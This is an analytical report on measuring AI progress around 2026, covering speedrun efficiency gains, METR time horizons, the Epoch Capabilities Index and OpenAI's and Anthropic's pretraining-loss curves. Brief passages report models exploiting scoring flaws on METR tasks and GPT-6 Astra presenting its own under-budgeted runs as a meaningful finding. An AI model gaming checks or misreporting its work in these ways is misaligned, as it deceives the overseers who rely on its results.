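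Much of this speedup came from catching up with existing work. METR sorted the records with the help of Anthropic's Claude and found that techniques taken directly from existing papers and software contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented during the contest 1.6x. On their own, the inventions would give a doubling time of more than two and a half years. Progress also slowed once contestants had used the existing techniques that were easy to adopt. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025, so the next halving took about 13 months.

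Gundlach's figure of 1.6x a year comes from this contest. The starting point was close to a 2019 design, so Gundlach spread the gain over the seven years since GPT-2. Nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Using the chips better contributed only about 1.1x, although the starting code was already well optimised.

Contestants can also win with tricks that work only at this size. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* reproduces a description in which the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale. Jordan tested this by scaling up the version from 18 October 2024, which had cut the small model's training time by a factor of at least 3.4. At 1.5 billion weights, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense benchmark, at a cost 2.5 times lower than that of an earlier replication. However, one of the contest's inventions, an optimiser called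 Muon, has since been used to train large models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.

The records leave out failed attempts, so it is hard to tell from them how much effort each improvement took. AI agents share the credit for four of the improvements. METR classifies all four as fairly shallow, though recent human records look much the same. Prime Intellect later tested newer models on a related track without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

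### What the progress consists of

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses the MIT experiments to argue that the eight-month estimate is mostly an artefact. A developer who switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, and then changed only the amount of compute, would seem in a historical fit to be making steady algorithmic progress.

Calling the gain an "artefact" understates it, because a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would have needed far more compute to keep up. But the argument is right that a developer with a fixed amount of compute can't use such a fit to predict next year's gain.

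The post's author guesses that core learning methods, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The author separately counts progress from longer contexts, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and techniques such as reinforcement learning that add abilities more than they save compute. Engineering gains are limited because chip utilization can't exceed 100%.

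They can also lead to double counting, which the author suspects in Dario Amodei's estimate of 4x a year. When a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use might drop from 60% to 40%. Engineers who bring it back up to 60% have achieved a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count that improvement twice. This is hard to check from outside, and the author admits to having no experience of training language models.

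As a sanity check, the post compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The author suggests that the 600-fold difference could be the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning methods, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x in seven years, or a doubling about every 13 months. The split is a guess made to fit the total, so it shows only that the post's account is possible.

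Forethought thinks the MIT paper may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. The paper treats mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of about 2x, but other studies found gains of 7x at 10^22 operations and 20x at 10^20, with the advantage still growing. If most gains need scale, a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual threefold yearly gain implies. But if compute keeps growing, restricting algorithmic research would be less effective, because large experiments make good methods easier to spot. It is less clear how fast progress would continue at constant compute, since larger models may open up improvements that nobody can find today. This uncertainty complicates forecasts of runaway progress.

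### Data and reinforcement learning

The MIT team trained every model on the same web text, so better data could not affect the measured savings. Beren (2025) had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the improvement comes from better data.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a direct test in which experimenters combined published model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. Loss isn't comparable across datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by 12x and better recipes by 3.7x. Together they reduced it by only about 15x, or 1.57x a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. Even with progress in public data included, the doubling time in this small-scale experiment was therefore longer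 than a year.

The result could be too high or too low for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering of their training text, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to the training recipe were meant to keep large runs stable, which does little for small runs. The experiment also left out synthetic data and the material that companies pay experts to write.

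Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality. Karpathy's replication matched the largest GPT-2 with about a third of the training tokens, but OpenAI had probably trained on a small dataset many times over. Gundlach estimates that better text at a fixed dataset size accounts for only a 2x to 4x gain, and that using the data more sensibly explains much of the rest.

These experiments can't test reinforcement learning at all, because a transformer with 3.6 million weights is far too weak to learn that way. A model that almost never solves a problem earns almost no rewards to learn from. Beren attributes the method's recent success partly to base models that had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

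The omission is large. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. An ablation of pretraining methods would have shown no progress at OpenAI in that time. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning also grow with scale, but nobody has published a measurement like the one for transformers and LSTMs. Such a measurement would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes last, and every earlier choice of data and training affects how well it works.

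## Benchmark trends and the length of tasks AI can complete

Tests of finished models capture the gains from reinforcement learning because the models have been through every stage of training. But they can't show how much of an improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. The best-known trend from such tests is METR's time horizon, whose estimated doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026.

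### How METR computes a time horizon

Each of METR's tasks is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR times professionals who have roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI models, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes, because the slowest time raises it more.

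METR then connects a model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s · (log₂ H − log₂ t)

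Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. The slope s is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Suppose a model succeeds in 73% of its runs on 30-minute tasks and 27% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. The log-odds are then about +1 and −1. Eight hours is four doublings of 30 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 0.5 per doubling. They reach zero after two doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at two hours. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches 2.8 doublings below two hours, so the 80% horizon is about 18 minutes.

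To estimate the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the best model's horizon rises from 30 minutes to two hours in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be larger than in this example. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them affects the length of the horizon much more than its doubling time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

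A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

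| Tasks and models | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| First suite, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3x |
| First suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x |
| First suite, models since 2024 | 109 days | 10x |
| January 2026 suite, with old estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6x |
| January 2026 suite, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| January 2026 suite, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
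| November 2026 suite | 3.6 months | 10x |

All of these doubling times are well under a year. The 95% interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days on the January suite, and from 129 to 211 days on the first suite. But the estimates don't show doubling times shortening steadily with each revision. The January figure for models since 2024 is shorter than the November figure, and the choice of starting year affects the estimate at least as much as the choice of suite.

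Part of the change in January came from new tasks rather than new models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched to a different evaluation program at the same time, but this had a much smaller effect.

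The estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

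On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues released an update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The exponential trend continued on the new tasks.

Estimated human times are again a problem for these longer tasks, because an error that grows with task length distorts the doubling time. Suppose the estimates were accurate for five-hour tasks but double the true time for forty-hour ones. An apparent rise from 5 to 40 hours would then be a rise from 5 to 20, which is two doublings instead of three. If the rise took 10.8 months, the true doubling time would be 5.4 months instead of 3.6.

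### Checks on the trend

The independent analyst ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found the doubling time much steadier than the horizons themselves, also looked at the effect of leaving out people who failed a task. This makes tasks look quicker than they are, because those who give up would often have been the slowest. Accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR points to an error in the other direction. The people it hires know little about a task beforehand, so they probably take longer than a professional who does similar work every day. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced one.

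Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption in METR's curve that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Fithian refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs almost steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's method counts both as a tenfold gain.

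Progress would then look too fast while the best models were crossing that flat stretch. METR's January figures fit this. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), doubling roughly every 2.7 months. From there to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, each doubling took between three and a half and four months. Comparing pairs of models is crude, but it suggests that the flat stretch helped produce the 89-day figure and that growth stayed fast afterwards, at about the rate METR reported a year later.

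### Why the horizon is not a measure of software progress

A longer horizon can come from better methods, a larger training run, or more compute while the model works on the task. METR compares models as their developers release them, so its trend combines all three. If hardware budgets stopped growing, the horizon might not keep doubling every 3.6 months.

The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues attributes a little over half of the yearly gain at the frontier to better algorithms and data in its central estimate. If the same share applied to time horizons, software progress alone would double the horizon about every 6.7 months. Nobody has shown that it does, and the share itself is very uncertain.

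Single models can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend on tasks where a model acts on its own, and Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company can get some future capability early through one exceptional increase in compute, but it can't repeat the increase with every release.

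Todd also describes a common argument that growth in the horizon should speed up, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader replied that people don't develop this way. Being able to build a major feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project with a million lines of code. The data don't yet settle the matter, because METR had too few tasks of that length until November.

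### The change of slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also sped up. Epoch AI believes a steeper trend began in early 2024, which matches Ho and colleagues' finding that the yearly gain nearly doubled.

The index and METR's trend agree reasonably well. The 16-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took 13 months. At the index's original ratio of five points to one doubling of the time horizon, that is about one doubling every four months. The two measures are not fully independent, though, because both depend heavily on programming.

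The acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have targeted both subjects, and checkable answers make reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the remaining measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. Models took that test without outside tools, a set-up that recent training had not focused on. But the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration.

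Averages can also hide differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Scores also shift as new results come in. Lee gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, and by late October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had it at 166. That two-point rise is nearly half the increase that once corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

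### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update also included work that a program can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

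Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the first result only if a design can meet METR's bar and still be one its staff wouldn't use. Ratings like these can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because they don't measure the distance between grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

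METR's tests of individual models show the same weakness. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

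A time horizon measured on checkable tasks probably overstates what a model can do in an ordinary job. In METR's first paper, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Code that passes every test can still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

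A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so it is not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models too few tokens for 22% of the runs to return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it made a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

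Before that round, Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it makes the average a poor measure of progress.

The next round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for having models check each other's work. There was some progress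 in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached a contractor's level.

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month while OpenAI's did not change. This record is too short and uneven to establish a trend, but it shows that two models with the same benchmark index can differ considerably at real work.

### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

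The most direct criticism of using these trends is the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares benchmark extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs on their internal work. The extrapolations convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. Naam finds that, at 80% success, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

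OpenAI's own account supports the direction of the gap. It reported in a November blog post that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The size of the gap is Naam's calculation and depends on the comparison used. Naam also compares the internal figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, which gives ratios of 133 and 177 and implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The lower ratios come from matching each company's model to its own index score. With the same internal horizons, they imply benchmark estimates of six to seven hours. The lower ratios are fairer because they don't count the difference between a company's model and a better one as part of the gap.

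Even then, one side of the comparison is an estimate that assumes index points still convert into hours as they used to. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks is a reason to doubt that the index tracks real work that closely. Critics have raised this objection with Naam. They have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, which is hard to check because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

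Another objection is that some requests are impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80% success. METR checks its tasks for faults, but employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done with the information they provide. Take the model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 18 minutes. If one request in ten were impossible at every length, the model would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to about 7 minutes, with no change in its ability. If more than one request in five were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, depending on how common they are.

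These points don't eliminate the gap, and a large one is plausible. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons varied widely in length and were much shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks.

Internal horizons can be much shorter than benchmark horizons and still grow as quickly. If they are 33 times shorter and double at the same rate, they are about five doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach today's benchmark level on real work in about 18 months. At seven months per doubling, it would take almost three years. That delay matters to anyone planning around when a capability will arrive.

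Naam also disputes the growth rate, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening. If that continues, the 18-month estimate is too short, and doubling times from benchmarks are a poor guide to progress in real work. This claim is the more damaging one, but the evidence for it is much thinner. At METR's rate, the horizon should grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months. A change in the kind of work employees give the models could hide an increase of that size, especially if they give better models harder jobs. If METR's rate applies to real work, a full year of internal figures on a stable set of tasks should show more than three doublings, which would be much harder to miss.

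## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published internal data on the pretraining loss of their models over several years. Measuring loss doesn't require choosing a set of tasks or estimating how long people take on them, which are the weak points of time horizons. But OpenAI's figures contain a sudden change of slope that is easy to misread.

### Why researchers track loss

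A benchmark answer is marked either right or wrong, so a model can improve for some time before its score changes. Loss responds to any change in the probabilities a model gives to the next token. It also doesn't hit a ceiling the way an exam score does. Lorica notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Pachocki gives a more basic reason to track pretraining loss. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a program can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits per token. GPT-4o's base model has a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test text, so in principle it could store that text in about 1.3 bits per token. In Pachocki's view, most of a model's intelligence comes from training this compressor, and the other methods mostly put that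 intelligence to use.

Loss also follows scaling laws, and Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In simple form, the law is

L = E + a · F^(−p)

L is the loss, F is effective compute, and E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited effective compute. The constants a and p have to come from experiments. Under this law, reducing the excess loss, L − E, from x to y takes (x/y)^(1/p) times as much effective compute.

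Suppose p is 0.1 and a model starts with an excess loss of 0.5. Each row of the table shows a further drop of 0.1.

| Excess loss | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 9x more |
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 18x more |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 58x more |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 1,024x more |

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss curve should flatten over time. Even a straight-line fall in loss implies that effective compute is growing by a larger factor each year.

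### The break in February 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's 13 base models since GPT-3.5, in a post that also proposed using loss to limit the pace of development. OpenAI scored all the models on the same text, taken from its own codebase and held out of their training.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss of about 0.876. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. It was much lower by GPT-6.2 Astra, and lower still for a model that OpenAI had not released.

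Two days later Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that met at a break point in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A model with a loss of 0.9 gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 40.7%. A year at the earlier pace would raise that to 41.6%, and a year at the later pace would raise it to 47.5%.

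The ratio of seven is less certain than the change of direction. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier slope is close to zero, so small errors in it change the ratio a lot. A true slope of 0.032 a year would give a ratio of about 5, and 0.012 would give 13.

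### Why capability did not grow seven times faster

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of what the break would mean for effective compute, but the estimate depends heavily on the floor. These figures again assume that p is 0.1 and start from a loss of 0.9.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth at the earlier slope | Yearly growth at the later slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3x | 6.7x |
| 0.4 | 1.6x | 42x |

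The doubling time goes from 34 months to 4.4 in the first row, and from 18 months to 2.2 in the second. Nobody can tell which row is more accurate without knowing the real floor and exponent for OpenAI's text.

In both rows, the exponential growth rate rises about eightfold. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so an eightfold increase in the growth rate should be obvious on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's frontier trend is 16.6 points a year, and eight times that would be about 133. The actual rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 16 points in 13 months.

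Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich addressed this mismatch in a METR research note on 5 December. They found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or METR's own capability index. Their explanation, as Techkoll summarises it, is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. Both indices let reasoning models write pages of working before they answer. OpenAI could therefore have raised its benchmark scores for years by teaching models to use those tokens, while the loss of the base models barely changed.

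Examples that Kaplan published on 4 December fit this account. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists them with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

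The explanation fits the years before 2026 better than it fits the break. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from a fall in loss of 0.028. At METR's later slope, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, which at the same ratio would add about 40 points. That ratio comes from only one pair of models, but if it is even roughly right, the gains from using more tokens must have slowed just as the base models began to improve quickly. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and compute from work on using more tokens to work on base models. METR offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

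*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) looked at each company's best scores on the Epoch index separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, when its pretraining loss was nearly flat. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in its index and the one that METR found in OpenAI's loss are therefore separate events, almost two years apart, and it would be a mistake to multiply them.

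Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more systematic test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from that loss and the release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) happened without any change in loss. The formula fits well, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

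Loss is also a poor predictor of which abilities a given improvement will bring. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis of OpenAI's graph.

### What could have caused the break

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI neglected or failed at pretraining for two years and then caught up. gw (2026), in the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built everything from o1 to the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o also fits the flat part of the curve, as does GPT-5.5's loss, which was similar to GPT-4.5's. The first months of the steep fall only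 brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached in early 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much a backlog could explain. At METR's slopes, loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, then by about 0.12 in the next nine months. Spread evenly over the four years, the total fall would have been a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier slope and less than a third of the later one. A backlog eventually runs out, so if gw is right, the curve should flatten during 2027. It had not flattened by November, since the unreleased model was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

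Larger training runs probably contributed too. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much. GPT-4.5 allows a rough estimate of the effect of size alone. Suppose it had five times the effective compute of GPT-4o, and this produced the whole drop of 0.028. The fall after February was about four times as large, and under the scaling law each further drop of the same size requires a larger multiple of compute. Scale alone would therefore have required more than 5^4, or 625, times the compute. No company could add that much hardware to a training run in nine months, so better methods or better data must have caused much of the fall, whether they were new or had not yet been used in a large run.

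The most discussed explanation for the break is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research, but the dates are evidence against it. OpenAI released the model in February or March 2026, and outside estimates are that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so it must have settled most of the methods in 2025. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) describes charts from OpenAI's report on research acceleration, in which researchers' use of AI coding tools rose by about 900% after July 2026. Most of that growth came after the break. The number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, even though the amount of code per person had grown about eightfold.

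AI may well have helped with the later models. These charts can't rule that out, because one good experiment can be worth many bad ones. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happened, the curve would have to steepen again, or at least stay steep after any backlog had run out.

Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to another with a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Suppose a text makes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 900 with the new one, and the total loss is 900 either way. The loss per token rises from 0.9 to 1.0, although the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the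 switch. If it doesn't, the years from 2023 to 2025 probably look flatter than they were, and the ratio of seven is too high. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain the drop that began in 2026.

The test text is another source of doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small. The small size is probably the lesser problem, because OpenAI scored all 13 models on the same text, and unusually easy or hard text would affect them all in much the same way.

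Whether the text is representative matters more. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single held-out dataset mixes many kinds of language, and introduces a benchmark that measures a model's fit to 546 domains. OpenAI used only code. If newer models train on more code than older ones did, their loss on code will fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov checked this with the open-weight models, using web text, code and a miscellaneous set, all written after the models' training data ended. Results on the three sets were strongly correlated, and the choice of set made little difference. This is fairly good evidence that using code did not create the break. Ivanov's check doesn't cover text from a company's own codebase, where newer models could have an advantage if they had trained on related files or earlier OpenAI models had written some of the code.

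None of these measurement problems seems large enough to explain the whole break. The backlog looks like the biggest cause, and larger runs seem to be part of the same catch-up.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data is a partial check, because its pretraining did not stall in the same way. Kaplan's article includes a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 (2023) to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index.

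In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this difference if a backlog explains much of OpenAI's break. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the smaller acceleration that the two companies may share.

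The loss values don't show which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Code full of repeated boilerplate is easier to predict than dense research code, so a weaker model could have the lower loss simply because its test was easier. A tokenizer that makes tokens 20% longer would raise every loss by about 20% and make every slope 20% steeper. The ratio between one company's earlier and later slopes would stay the same, so the timing and sharpness of a bend are the safest things to compare.

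Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that in many cases the figure was far lower.

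These statements matter for historical estimates of software progress, which often rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute models used. If outsiders estimate that a model used 4 × 10^26 operations when it used 10^26, they credit hardware with two doublings that came from software. The effect on the estimated rate of progress depends on whether the errors have grown. If every Claude model since 2023 had used a quarter of its estimated compute, the estimates of efficiency would be too low, but the estimated growth rate would still be right. If only the recent compute estimates are too high, software has been improving faster than those studies found, and its share of progress at the frontier would be larger than Ho and colleagues' estimate of slightly more than half.

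Kaplan can see Anthropic's training records, so this is better evidence than an outsider's guess at the company's compute. But "dominated" gives no amount, and a limit of 10^26 doesn't show how much Anthropic's training runs grew from year to year. The limit also covers only single training runs, not the experiments that led to them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so researchers may have used a great deal of hardware to find the methods that let final runs use little compute.

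## METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

Kaplan made his claims about algorithmic progress as an insider. Outsiders had already examined some of Anthropic's internal records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, a month before Kaplan's article. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI helping with the research.

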